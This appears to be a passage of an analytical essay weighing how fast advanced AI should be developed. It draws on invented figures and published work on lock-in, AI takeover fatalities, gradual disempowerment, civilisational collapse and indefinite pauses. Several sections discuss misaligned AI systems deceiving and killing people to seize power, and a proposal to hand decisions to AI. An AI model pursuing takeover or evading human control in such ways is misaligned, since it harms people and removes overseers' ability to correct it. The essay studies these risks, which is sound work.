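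| AGI comes later, and so does lock-in | Year 7 | Year 10 | 3 |
| Only AGI comes later | Year 7 | Year 8 | 1 |
| Only lock-in comes later | Year 5 | Year 10 | 5 |

If AGI and the date when values become permanent are both delayed by two years, people have two more years to think before anything becomes permanent. If only AGI is delayed, they gain no time and lose two years in which AI could have helped them think. The second case might happen if a treaty set a fixed date for dividing up space, or if a regime were already entrenching itself by ordinary means.

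Delaying lock-in without slowing AI would give people the same two years, with AI's help throughout. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that treaties on space or on the rights of digital beings could expire unless countries renewed them, and that governments could temporarily ban claims to resources in space. These measures would fail if AGI made one group powerful enough to ignore them. Delaying AGI might then be the only way to delay lock-in.

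Delaying AGI can also prevent a dictator from making his values permanent, because he might lose power before it arrives. If he has a 7% chance of losing power each year, there is about a 14% chance that he will lose it during a two-year delay. But a democratic government could also fall in that time.

### Whether later values would be better

The case for delay rests partly on past moral progress. If someone had locked in the prevailing values of 1750, slavery might have remained legal forever. People today probably have serious moral blind spots too, and very few have thought about how to treat digital minds. More time would also let more people help decide which values become permanent. Values locked in within the next few years would mostly reflect the wishes of a few companies and governments.

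On the other hand, values and institutions can get worse. MacAskill notes that leaders have recently entrenched their power in several countries, including Russia, Turkey and Belarus. He also suggests that the American founders may already have shaped the distant future. The liberal values they wrote into the Constitution have survived in recognisable form for over 250 years, and could last indefinitely if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds them into institutions that AGI enforces. Anyone who likes those values and expects them to decline has a reason to want AGI sooner.

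The effect of delay therefore depends partly on whether present institutions are better or worse than their likely replacements. Suppose, with invented figures, that the leading country has a 2% chance each year of becoming authoritarian if it is a democracy, and a 3% chance of becoming a democracy if it is authoritarian. Suppose also that lock-in is worth 0.5 under a democracy and 0.2 under an authoritarian government. If the country is a democracy today, a two-year delay lowers K by 2.3%, from 0.5 to about 0.488. If it is authoritarian today, the same delay raises K by nearly 9%, from 0.2 to about 0.218.

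For the democracy, the delay would leave K unchanged if two years of reflection made either kind of lock-in about 2.4% better. Without that improvement, a three-year delay would lower K by 3.4%. This is slightly more than the 3.2% drop that would cancel the benefit of cutting extinction risk from 10% to 7%.

Another argument for speed is that AI may help people reflect. An essay in Forethought's newsletter proposes handing important decisions to philosophically reflective AI systems, because they would be more likely than people to answer moral questions correctly and less likely to make horrendous moral errors. The essay acknowledges the worry that this would disenfranchise humans, but argues that the default course disenfranchises far more beings in more serious ways. If such systems are possible, delaying them also delays the best available moral advice. But an irreversible handover would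 itself be a lock-in, and it would be hard to tell a system that reasons well about morality from one that is merely persuasive. The proposal therefore supports building these systems early as advisers more strongly than it supports giving them early control.

Evidence could settle some of this disagreement. Trends in democracy matter most in the few countries that could plausibly lead in AI, so world averages are a poor guide. Researchers could also bring together people from different moral traditions, give them time, information and AI assistance to reconsider their views, and check a year later whether any changes had lasted. If the groups moved closer together and stayed there, more time before lock-in would look valuable. If they remained as far apart as before, extra time would mainly affect which group's values became permanent.

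It would also help to know whether governments would use a delay to settle questions such as the status of digital minds, because otherwise values would only drift in that time. Experiments on how well an AI system's goals survive further training would indicate how soon after AGI anyone could enforce a permanent constitution. If that would only be possible decades after AGI, there is less reason to delay AGI for the sake of better values.

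### When the permanent values belong to AI systems

The values that become permanent might not be human. After an AI takeover, the AI systems could use the same copies, backups and claims to space to preserve their own goals. Some or all of the people alive at the time might survive.

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), written for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would have about a 25% chance of killing everyone and that, on average, about half of all people would die. He considers three causes of death: the AI systems might kill people to win or keep power, their industry might make the Earth uninhabitable, or they might specifically want people dead.

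Industry accounts for the largest share of Greenblatt's estimate, with a 15% chance of extinction. It is also the danger that the AI systems could avoid most easily. Greenblatt thinks that keeping humans alive would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources eventually available, so even a very slight wish to keep people alive could be enough. He puts the chance of such a wish at about 85%, but thinks there is a 20% chance that it would not save people, perhaps because the systems were impatient or were racing one another. A slight wish would not stop them from killing people to win power in the first place.

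Other people give very different estimates. One reader of the notes gave no more than a 10–15% chance that the systems would care even a little. John Clark Levin, writing on the forum LessWrong, expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. He thinks people would fight back, so they are unlikely to die passively as a side effect of industrial growth.

Greenblatt thinks this disagreement should have little effect on what anyone does, because a takeover would probably make the future much worse whether or not people survived. For someone who counts only extinction, however, raising the chance that a takeover kills everyone from 10% to 90% makes preventing takeovers nine times as important.

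Counting only extinction can also make a beneficial slowdown look harmful. Suppose that a slowdown lowers the risk of AI takeover from 20% to 12%, but that the longer wait adds three percentage points to the risk of extinction from war and pandemics. If a quarter of takeovers kill everyone, the total risk of extinction rises from 5% to 6%, so the slowdown looks harmful. But the combined risk of takeover or extinction falls from 20% to 15%, which makes the slowdown look beneficial if takeover is about as bad as extinction.

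The principle Max-PS seeks only the survival of human-originating civilisation. MacAskill and Assadi explain in *Beyond Existential Risk* that the belief that only extinction has lasting effects supports this principle. People who hold that belief might instead adopt Maxipok, the broader principle of minimising existential risk. But existential risk includes permanent tyranny, and on their view the effects of tyranny would fade too.

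| Outcome | If extinction means that all humans die | Under Max-PS |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover, some people survive | Not counted | Not counted |
| AI takeover, all humans die, AI civilisation continues | A loss | Not counted |
| Pandemic kills everyone, no successors | A loss | A loss |

Max-PS therefore gives little reason to work on AI alignment, which Ord ranked as the highest priority in *The Precipice*. A follower of Max-PS might want AI sooner, since machines could survive a pandemic that people could not. The main exception would be an AI likely to destroy itself as well as humanity.

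Few people who worry about AI takeover would accept this. But MacAskill points out that anyone who thinks a takeover would be bad in the long term has already judged that an AI civilisation would be worse than one under human control. He sees no strong reason to trust that judgment while refusing to judge whether a future dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China.

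### Whether an AI civilisation would be a loss

Matthew Barnett, a critic of proposals to pause AI, objects to the usual utilitarian case for delay, which applies Bostrom's 2003 argument for caution to AI. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), he says this treats AI like an asteroid. An asteroid could leave the universe empty, whereas AI systems that replaced humanity would probably build their own civilisation. Total utilitarians want as much well-being as possible, whoever has it, so he argues that they need some reason to think the AI civilisation would contain less.

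Barnett considers two reasons and finds both weak. The first is that unaligned AI systems might not be conscious. He replies that consciousness may not be rare, because it seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and humans, whose last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. Most theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and machines could process information in the same way. Even an AI with a pointless goal, such as making paperclips, might enjoy achieving it.

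The other possible reason is that aligned AI systems would inherit a human wish to fill the universe with happy beings. Barnett doubts that many people have this wish. Few are total utilitarians, and many want to preserve wild nature even where a utilitarian would rather use the land for computers running huge numbers of happy minds. He expects aligned systems mainly to produce goods for the people alive at the time. Unaligned systems would learn many human moral concepts from their training data and might be more utilitarian than people.

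Barnett concludes that, on a total utilitarian view, alignment work could plausibly be about neutral, neither good nor bad overall. He thinks that only "human species preservationism", which values the species over and above its present members, clearly supports delaying AI for a long time. Someone with this view might postpone a cure for ageing by a century to reduce the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, even though billions of people would die early as a result. Barnett rejects this view as speciesist.

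The argument depends on *a*, the value of an AI civilisation as a fraction of the value of a human-controlled one. If a two-year slowdown lowers the risk of takeover by three percentage points, it gains 0.03 × (1 − *a*) of the value of a human-controlled future. If waiting loses only a billionth of that value per year, that gain would justify a delay of 300,000 years even if *a* were 0.99. If each year of waiting also carries a 0.1% risk of extinction from other causes, the two-year slowdown is worthwhile only if *a* is below about 0.93. If *a* is above 1, preventing takeover is harmful. Barnett's case for neutrality therefore depends on there being no good evidence that *a* is, on average, even slightly below 1.

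Critics say there is some evidence. They expect most of the value in a rich civilisation to come from people who deliberately create it, not from the side effects of ordinary consumption. Some people are known to want to do this, even if only a few, while the goals of AI systems are unknown. Two civilisations that both try to create good experiences, but disagree modestly about which experiences are good, could achieve very different amounts of value by either one's standards. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Barnett quotes, thinks it is as accurate to compare AI systems to corporations as to children. He imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and pursuing its own version of profit.

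A takeover would also be some evidence about the AI systems' character, since systems that deceived and killed people to gain power would have shown little concern for other minds. This evidence is weaker if humans in control would have been just as selfish.

Another reply is more useful for deciding on pace because it doesn't require knowing *a*. If humans stay in control and later learn that AI systems are conscious and have good values, they can share power or hand it over, but if AI systems take control first, people probably can't take it back. Uncertainty about *a* is therefore a reason to wait, as long as people would learn something in that time and act on it. This uncertainty doesn't justify a very long delay if many people would die in the meantime, which is Barnett's main concern, or if human rulers would refuse to share power whatever they learned.

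Some people reject the utilitarian framework. They care about their descendants and human culture, and think that is a reasonable basis for preferring a human future. Barnett would call this preference speciesist, but people can hold it without claiming to be impartial.

### Losing control without a takeover

Human influence could also disappear without AI systems seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well because they need people. People influence these institutions openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also by being needed as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, labor has received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

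If AI does most of this work, both kinds of influence weaken. Companies that insist on human decisions lose business to those that don't, and governments competing with foreign rivals face similar pressure. Governments funded by AI companies could neglect their citizens, as oil-rich states often do. Losing influence in one area then speeds up its loss in others, because companies can spend their profits on lobbying and on changing public opinion.

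Trying to fix one part of the problem can make another worse. If the government supported everyone who had lost a job to AI, they would still have an income but would depend on the government for it. The government would gain power over its citizens just as it stopped needing their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of this loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but no longer influence what most of the economy is for. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy or food, because AI systems can use the same resources more profitably. Both count as success in an extinction-only analysis unless everyone eventually dies.

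Aligning each AI system with its user does not solve this problem, because competition could push all the owners to replace more people even if every system did exactly what its owner asked. The scenario also largely falls outside Greenblatt's estimates, because his definition of takeover excludes power that AI systems gain through trades with humans, provided the systems mostly honor those trades.

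Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts assume too little resistance. He says they include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out serious social conflict and feedback that might stop it. People could react before AI has done most of the damage, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. He suggests that the expectation of powerful AI may cause serious disruption, in addition to any caused by the technology itself.

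This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline. Jedlička's historical examples show that societies do redirect technology, but not that resistance would succeed in this case. Kulveit and colleagues argue that resistance would be hard to coordinate because pressures in the economy, politics and culture reinforce one another, and that governments with advanced AI might be able to stop unrest before it had any effect.

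This disagreement affects the choice of pace mainly through whether people would use the extra time. If Jedlička is right, slower development would give unions, voters and legislatures more chances to object, and perhaps make the conflict less violent. If competition overwhelms every attempt to resist, a slowdown only postpones the same result. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent that result, but they propose measuring how much influence people still have. One measure is the share of major company decisions that AI systems make. If that share kept rising during a slowdown, the extra time would not be protecting human control.

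## What a collapse followed by recovery does to the calculation

Unlike a locked-in regime, which matters because nobody can undo it, a collapse followed by recovery is temporary. An analysis that counts only extinction leaves it out, even though it could kill billions of people and the civilisation that followed might be quite unlike the present one.

The usual reason for setting collapse aside comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) retells his comparison of three outcomes for a world of ten billion people: peace, a nuclear war that kills nine billion, and a slightly bigger war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the step from the first war to the second was worse than the step from peace to the first war, because the second war also prevents all the lives that would have come later. If there would have been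 50 quadrillion of those lives, a figure from MacAskill's book, nine billion deaths are less than one five-millionth of the loss from extinction.

Someone who counts only people now alive would see the first war as nine tenths as bad as the second. But to ignore the first war, even someone who accepts Parfit's ranking must also assume that the survivors would rebuild and then do as well as people would have done without the war.

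### Whether survivors would last and rebuild

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause human extinction?* (2020), Luisa Rodriguez defines a collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems, such as industrial farming, power and government, for more than six months. She considers three catastrophes and judges how likely each is to lead to extinction within about a generation.

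| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage, a harsher winter, perhaps biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to between 80,000 and 8,000. In the mildest case, she expects leftover food and goods to keep some people alive for one to ten years, long enough to learn to farm. Between one and two billion people are probably subsistence farmers already. Survivors would also live in scattered groups, so a drought that killed one group need not affect the rest. If eight million survivors formed 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the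 chance of losing all of them would be about one in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, that chance would be 45%, but she doubts that groups that large would be so likely to die out.

Rodriguez acknowledges that this arithmetic assumes each group's fate is independent of the others'. A single danger with a 5% chance of killing every group, such as an engineered disease that persisted in animals, would keep the risk of extinction at 5% or more no matter how many groups there were. As evidence that survival might not be easy, she also describes the Franklin expedition, whose more than 100 well-supplied men died in the Arctic because they lacked the hunting skills of the Inuit who lived there.

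Rebuilding after a collapse is harder than surviving it, but MacAskill's book argues that people could probably rebuild even after a catastrophe that killed 99% of them. His main example is Hiroshima, where some areas had power again within a day of the bombing, and a bank 380 metres from the centre of the blast reopened within two days. This is good evidence of human determination, but Hiroshima had an intact country around it, and survivors of a worldwide collapse would have no outside help. His point about farming is stronger. Survivors would have modern seeds, and even those who knew nothing about agriculture would know that it was possible.

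MacAskill worries most about reindustrialisation. The first industrial revolution used coal from near the surface, and most of that is gone. Charcoal can replace it for some purposes, including making steel in Brazil, but early steam engines were inefficient and needed a lot of fuel. Their makers improved them while using them to pump water out of coal mines and build more engines. A society without cheap coal might never start that process. A few large deposits remain near the surface, perhaps enough to industrialise once more.

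Jehn (2024) estimated that a complete restart would take about 5,000 years under favorable conditions, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. The total includes about 2,000 years to get from hunting and gathering to established farming, 2,500 to reach a complex pre-industrial society, and 500 to industrialise. The 2,500-year figure has the best support because it comes from 23 historical records of societies growing more complex. Jehn found no dedicated research on the last stage, so he based that estimate on the falling share of workers in agriculture.

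Most collapses would not send everyone back to hunting and gathering, and survivors could copy machines instead of inventing them. China, for example, cut the share of its workforce in farming from about 80% to 25% in 50 years by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere. A Happier World, a video series that summarises MacAskill's book, suggests that recovery from 99% deaths could take centuries. Jehn is less confident of recovery. He expects survivors to return to pre-industrial levels in a few thousand years if the environment is still suitable, but thinks further progress is quite uncertain because industrialisation arguably began independently only once.

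All of this evidence is weak. According to A Happier World, no collapse in history has killed more than 20% of the world's population, so every estimate for a collapse that kills 90% or 99% is an extrapolation. Rodriguez calls her work a first step and says she spent five to ten hours on how people would survive the first years, relying on popular books, newspaper articles and interviews. Even so, 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* suggests that she may have studied the question longer than anyone else.

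### What a collapse costs

The loss from a collapse has four parts: the immediate deaths and suffering, the chance that survivors never fully recover, the delay if they do, and any difference between the rebuilt civilisation's future and the one it replaced. Let i be the immediate loss, r the chance of full recovery, d the share of the future lost to delay, and q the value of the rebuilt civilisation's future compared with ours. If the future without a collapse is worth 1, and a failed recovery is worth nothing, the cost of a collapse is

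C = i + 1 − r(1 − d)q.

For someone who counts all future generations, i and d are tiny. A delay of 5,000 years is five millionths of a billion-year future. A slow recovery also gives natural disasters more time to kill the survivors, but at one chance in a million per year, that adds only half a percentage point to the risk of extinction over 5,000 years. The loss therefore depends almost entirely on r and q.

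Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), considers q the more important of the two. In a comment on A Happier World's script, he wrote that extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery are both unlikely, though he couldn't rule them out. He was more concerned about which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, since they might be much worse than today's.

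In *Better Futures*, MacAskill gives two reasons to expect this. A catastrophe could destroy existing democracies, and he thinks the world is more democratic now than it would probably be if history ran again. He also expects people after a catastrophe to be less cooperative, trusting, impartial and open-minded. Neither reason is conclusive. After several thousand years, the culture of the first survivors might have little influence, and their descendants might have learned from the ruins to be careful with dangerous technology. But they would also have inherited instructions for building that technology, and might reach advanced AI with less mature institutions.

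The next table uses invented figures. Without a collapse, civilisation has a 90% chance of getting through the transition to advanced AI, and the future that follows is worth 0.50, so the expected value is 0.45. After a collapse, it has a 90% chance of recovering. The table omits the immediate loss and the delay because they are very small on this scale.

| Rebuilt civilisation | Chance of getting through the AI transition | Value of the future if it does | Expected value after collapse | Cost, as a share of extinction |
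|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does as well as ours | 90% | 0.50 | 0.405 | 10% |
| Handles AI better | 95% | 0.50 | 0.428 | 5% |
| Handles AI worse | 80% | 0.50 | 0.360 | 20% |
| Handles AI worse and has worse values | 80% | 0.40 | 0.288 | 36% |

If the rebuilt civilisation did more than 11% better than ours, the long-run loss would become a gain. This is no reason to welcome a collapse, because there is no evidence for such an improvement and the table gives almost no weight to the billions who would die. Readers who find this weighting unacceptable can give i a much larger value, which makes collapse worse in every row.

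A collapse can also be worse than extinction. A discussion of *Fruit picking as an existential risk* places most non-extinction catastrophes between 0 and 1 on a scale of loss where extinction is 1, but places a catastrophe above 1 if it turns a future that was good on average into one that is bad on average. It also raises the problem of repeated collapses, each of which leaves fewer easily accessible resources. If the chance of recovery were 90% the first time and 70% the second, the chance of recovering from both would be 63%.

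### Collapse during a delay and collapse caused by AI

Even if a collapse were only a tenth as bad as extinction, it could affect how fast AI should be developed, because it may be much more likely. MacAskill says, for example, that a pandemic is far more likely to kill a large part of humanity than to kill everyone.

Waiting for advanced AI prolongs exposure to such disasters. Bostrom suggests that an aligned superintelligence could help countries avoid war and counter new bioweapons. He also expects the background risk to grow as other powerful technologies appear. For a planner acting for humanity, the expected loss from waiting another year therefore includes both the yearly chance of extinction and the yearly chance of collapse multiplied by C.

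In the earlier example, such a planner's best wait was 38 years. Now assume that there is also a 0.5% chance of collapse each year, and that a successful launch would end this danger along with the background risk of extinction. The best wait falls to 34 years if the rebuilt civilisation would do as well as ours, and to 28 if it would handle AI worse and have worse values. Counting only extinction would therefore make the recommended wait too long.

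But AI could also cause a collapse. It could help a small group design a pathogen or attack power and water systems in many countries at once. Governments might fight a nuclear war over AI leadership, especially if one believed that losing the race would leave it permanently at its rival's mercy. MacAskill also lists enormous numbers of drones, space-based weapons and failed takeover attempts by misaligned AI as possible causes.

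Slower development would probably reduce some of these dangers, because developing vaccines, fixing vulnerable software and negotiating all take time. Its effect on others is harder to predict. A longer race gives a government that fears falling behind more time to start a war, but also more time to reach an agreement. Slower progress might also lead misaligned systems to attempt a takeover while they are still too weak to succeed. This could replace some permanent takeovers with recoverable disasters, which would be an improvement even though collapse would be more likely.

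A delay reduces the total chance of collapse if it lowers the risk from the transition by more than the extra waiting adds. Each year of delay adds the difference between the yearly chance of collapse before advanced AI and the yearly chance after the transition. If these are 0.4% and 0.1%, a two-year delay adds about 0.6 percentage points. If the transition would otherwise carry a 5% chance of collapse, the delay must bring that below about 4.4% to reduce the total.

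| Effect of the two-year delay on the transition | Change in transition danger | Added by waiting | Total change in the chance of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments use the time well, and the danger falls to 4% | −1.0 points | +0.6 points | −0.4 points |
| They make little use of it, and the danger falls to 4.7% | −0.3 points | +0.6 points | +0.3 points |
| Disputes over enforcement raise the danger to 5.5% | +0.5 points | +0.6 points | +1.1 points |

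If the transition lasts three years whenever it begins, a delay doesn't shorten it, so it would be a mistake to compare only the yearly danger now with the yearly danger during the transition. Delay helps only if it makes those three years safer or if the world would remain more dangerous afterwards. In the second case, if the lasting hazard were 0.6% a year instead of 0.1%, waiting two years would avoid about 0.4 percentage points of risk over any fixed period.

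Counting collapse can reverse a recommendation in either direction. Suppose a slowdown lowers the risk of extinction by 0.3 percentage points but raises the risk of collapse by 2 points. It is worthwhile only if a collapse is less than roughly 15% as bad as extinction, so it is worthwhile in the first two rows of the table of costs but not in the last two. Suppose a different slowdown raises the risk of extinction by 0.1 points, because of the longer wait, but lowers the risk of an AI-caused collapse by 2 points. It looks harmful if we count only extinction, but it is beneficial if a collapse is more than about 5% as bad as extinction.

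The cause of a collapse may also affect how bad it is. Survivors of a war fought with AI weapons would have a reason to be careful with AI next time, at least if they rebuilt within a few generations and still remembered why the war had happened. Survivors of a natural pandemic during a delay would learn nothing about AI from it. But an AI-caused collapse might leave behind working weapons or hostile systems, which would make recovery harder. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, so there is little basis for treating one kind of collapse as worse than the other.

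### Smaller disasters as warnings

Most AI disasters would probably fall far short of a collapse. An attack that cut off a region's electricity for a month, or an outbreak that killed a million people, would leave civilisation intact but could change how governments treat AI. If governments responded by testing systems more carefully, the risk of a later catastrophe might fall.

There is some evidence that societies learn from repeated shocks. The archaeological study that Jehn used for his first stage found that prehistoric populations recovered faster from a decline if they had already been through many. Jehn infers that modern civilisation, which has little such experience, might recover slowly. But recovering from a familiar kind of shock is different from preventing a new one. MacAskill thinks warnings have a real but limited benefit, and notes that the world is not much better prepared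 for another pandemic than it was before COVID-19. In some ways it is worse prepared, because pandemics have become a more partisan subject and confidence in vaccines seems to have fallen.

A frightened government might also react badly. It could hand AI development to the military, or take emergency powers and keep them, and that unchecked power could lead to lasting tyranny. It might speed up its own AI programme if it blamed the disaster on a foreign rival.

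The pace of development affects whether a warning comes in time to be useful. A legislature that needs two years to investigate an accident and pass a law will be too late if much more dangerous systems arrive after one year, but could act in time if they arrive after three. Slower progress therefore makes warnings more valuable, if governments have already planned measured responses. Otherwise, the first proposals available after a disaster may be those that give the most power to whoever is in charge.

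## Lasting benefits and the danger of never getting them

A collapse followed by recovery delays progress, while many of the benefits that people hope for from advanced AI bring forward something that would have happened anyway. If researchers would have cured a disease in 2045 and AI lets them cure it in 2035, people who would have died of it in those ten years survive, but medicine after 2045 is no better than it would have been. By contrast, a fairer system of government that lasts and would never otherwise have existed makes every later year better. An extinction-only analysis counts neither kind of benefit.

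### Four ways to change the curve

Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, expresses this difference mathematically. He draws a curve, v(t), of how much value humanity produces at each moment from now until it ends. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future. An action can change the curve in four simple ways:

- An advancement shifts the curve to the left, so that humanity reaches every level earlier by the same amount of time.
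- A speed-up squeezes the curve horizontally, so that humanity achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010.
- A gain raises the whole curve by a fixed amount.
- An enhancement raises the whole curve by a fixed percentage.

The next table compares them using invented figures. Humanity lasts a million years and produces 1 unit of value a year today, 90 a year on average and 100 a year at the end, so the whole future is worth 90 million units.

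| Change | New curve | Value added if the end date is fixed | Value added if the end also comes sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement of one year | v(t + 1) | +99 | −1 |
| Speed-up of 1% | v(1.01t) | About +99,000 | About −891,000 |
| Gain of 1 unit a year | v(t) + 1 | +1,000,000 | Does not apply |
| Enhancement of 1% | 1.01 × v(t) | +900,000 | Does not apply |

With a fixed end date, an advancement replaces a year at today's level (1 unit) with an extra year at the final level (100 units), a gain of 99 units. If the end also comes a year sooner, humanity skips a year at today's level without gaining an extra year at the final level. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), which Forethought published, Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song overall.

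The end date is fixed if humanity lasts until the sun burns out or an asteroid hits, but it moves if progress itself causes the end, for example through a weapon that destroys civilisation soon after someone invents it. Ord doesn't claim to know which is more likely or conclude that progress is bad. He objects that the usual economic case for progress assumes an endless future, in which there is always more of the curve to bring forward, and he finds this uncomfortably similar to a Ponzi scheme.

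Even with a fixed end date, the value of an advancement doesn't grow with the length of the future, but the value of an enhancement does, as does the value of avoiding extinction. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% increases the expected value of the future by 1.25%, as much as a 1.25% enhancement would. Like Bostrom in "Astronomical Waste", Ord therefore finds that earlier progress is rarely worth as much as a better chance of survival.

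Many apparent speed-ups, gains and enhancements are actually advancements, because someone else would have made the same improvement later. *Past and future trajectory changes* excludes such improvements from its definition of a trajectory change. Farming, for instance, greatly accelerated human progress, but people in at least five parts of the world developed it independently, so the first farmers probably only brought the acceleration forward. Likewise, a company that builds AGI first probably only brings its arrival forward if several rivals are close behind.

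### Which benefits depend on speed

AI complicates the choice between a fixed and a moving end date because it could cause the end. Suppose AGI carries a 10% risk of extinction whenever it arrives, and survivors immediately reach 100 units a year and stay there until a fixed date a million years away. Bringing AGI forward by a year gives up one year at today's level, worth 1 unit, for a 90% chance of an extra year worth 100. The expected gain is 89 units, so speed is worthwhile if it leaves the risk unchanged. But if hurrying raised the risk of extinction by even one in a million, it would cancel the gain.

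Earlier cures look far more important to someone who counts only people now alive than to someone who also counts future people. If AI prevented all the deaths in a two-year period, about 124 million, and each of those people lived another 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's models, they would gain about 174 billion years of life. That is about 0.002% of all the years lived in a future where the population stays at ten billion for a million years.

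| Benefit of AI | Kind of change | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Cures and wealth come earlier | Advancement | Speed |
| AI saves a species or ecosystem that would have disappeared | Gain | Speed, since help must come before the loss |
| Institutions or moral understanding are better when lock-in happens | Enhancement | The quality of the transition |
| AI helps defend against pandemics or asteroids | Lower risk of extinction | Speed, and whether attackers get equally powerful tools |

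Of these benefits, better values and institutions are the hardest to get by developing AI faster. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) suggests that AI systems could help countries make promises that others can trust, and so avoid wars and arms races. But it adds that greater human control over the future is an improvement only if the values that gain influence are good and represent broad interests.

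A fast transition could therefore deliver every cure on time and still leave the world permanently worse. In the invented example, an institution that made all later years 1% worse would remove 900,000 units, about as much as 9,000 years of advancement would add. But a slow transition doesn't guarantee better institutions.

### A future that never arrives

An advancement adds little to the long-term future because the benefit would have come anyway. This reasoning fails if a delay means the benefit never comes. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never develops the technology it needs for a much larger or better future. Bostrom called this kind of disaster a crunch in 2002. An analysis that counts only extinction leaves it out.

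Some longtermists argue that never developing advanced AI would be nearly as bad as extinction, because without it people could not settle other star systems, end scarcity or protect themselves from every natural disaster. They imagine that humanity gives up AI out of fear and lives on Earth about as well as today for another 100,000 years, until a supervolcano erupts or an asteroid hits. Humanity would then have achieved perhaps a billionth of what was possible. The difference between a billionth and nothing is negligible compared with a future that achieves half.

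This could make a pause harmful even if it reduced the risk of extinction. For example, a pause might lower the risk from 10% to 7% but have some chance of never ending. If permanent stagnation is worth nothing, the pause does more harm than good when that chance is above 3.2%. If stagnation is worth half as much as a successful transition, the threshold is about 7%.

The figure of a billionth holds only if value grows in proportion to the number of worlds people settle. Someone who thinks a free and happy civilisation on one planet is already close to the best possible will find stagnation much less bad. A ban on AI would also leave other technologies free to advance. The rest of the American economy has grown since 1990 even though nuclear power capacity has hardly increased.

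The illustration also works only if the ban lasts until a disaster ends humanity. If natural disasters have a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everyone, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving those 100,000 years. It could lift the ban at any point during them.

Dangers that people create are more urgent. If advanced AI would remove a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from war and engineered pandemics, a century-long ban would reduce the future's expected value by about 10%, and a 700-year ban would reduce it by half. An extinction-only analysis can include this loss because it results from people dying out during the ban, but would not include the loss if people survived and never lifted the ban.

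### Whether a pause would end

The last item on Bostrom's list of ways a pause could go wrong is a pause that "calcifies into a de facto permaban", or that governments keep extending without ever deciding to make it permanent. He compares this to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Each time the launch date arrived, decision-makers might find a reason to wait. This could happen even if everyone was rational. If the people in charge were always healthy and not very old, each group in turn might prefer to wait a few decades.

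Bostrom expects competition to keep a pause from becoming permanent in most cases. A leading developer that pauses alone has to decide whether to resume once a rival catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, particularly if it came from a political movement that stigmatised superintelligence. He thinks a tightly enforced global ban carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent, because development could not continue anywhere.

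A global ban would also keep people from seeing what they were missing. The economist Robin Hanson thinks that opponents of big changes have typically blocked them indefinitely. One reader of his blog replied that the evidence that this does harm comes from individual regions. When one region blocks a technology, people can see what others gain from it. If every country paused AI, people couldn't make that comparison.

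Past moratoriums give mixed evidence about how long an AI pause would last. Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, notes that scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, whereas moratoriums on human cloning became lasting bans. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month nuclear moratorium that became part of a complete phase-out. Barnett gave a 10–50% chance that legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. This includes bans that eventually end, so it isn't an estimate of the chance of permanent stagnation.

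His best argument concerns the standard for ending a pause. If developers must prove that a system is safe, and nobody knows how to rule out hidden intentions, the pause will continue by default. Letting them resume after passing specified tests would avoid this, though someone would have to design tests demanding enough to be useful. Carlsmith points out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that shutting down nearly all AI work could also stop the alignment research that the pause was supposed to allow time for.

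Maintaining a ban for centuries is much harder than extending it for a few years. Barnett noted in 2023 that the price of computing had halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. Even if an international ban made hardware ten times as expensive, further progress could cancel the increase in about a decade, and algorithms would improve as well. He concluded that a ban lasting more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state.

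The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, favors a halt. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposals recommends monitoring and restricting advanced chips, restricting the publication of better algorithms, and steering key researchers towards safer work. MIRI argues that this system would help prevent authoritarian lock-in if countries built it together. But the last two measures would also limit what people publish and study.

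Barnett's conclusion may be too pessimistic about a ban lasting a few decades. Regulation has held back nuclear power in the United States, and laws have held back human cloning, without a police state. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly if money and talented people moved to other fields. But the nuclear and cloning precedents cover only about 50 years.

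Over a longer period, the ban lasts only if each new generation decides to keep it. If each generation lasts 25 years and has a 95% chance of keeping the ban, it has about a 13% chance of lasting 1,000 years. Even if each generation has a 99% chance of keeping it, the ban has practically no chance of lasting 100,000 years.

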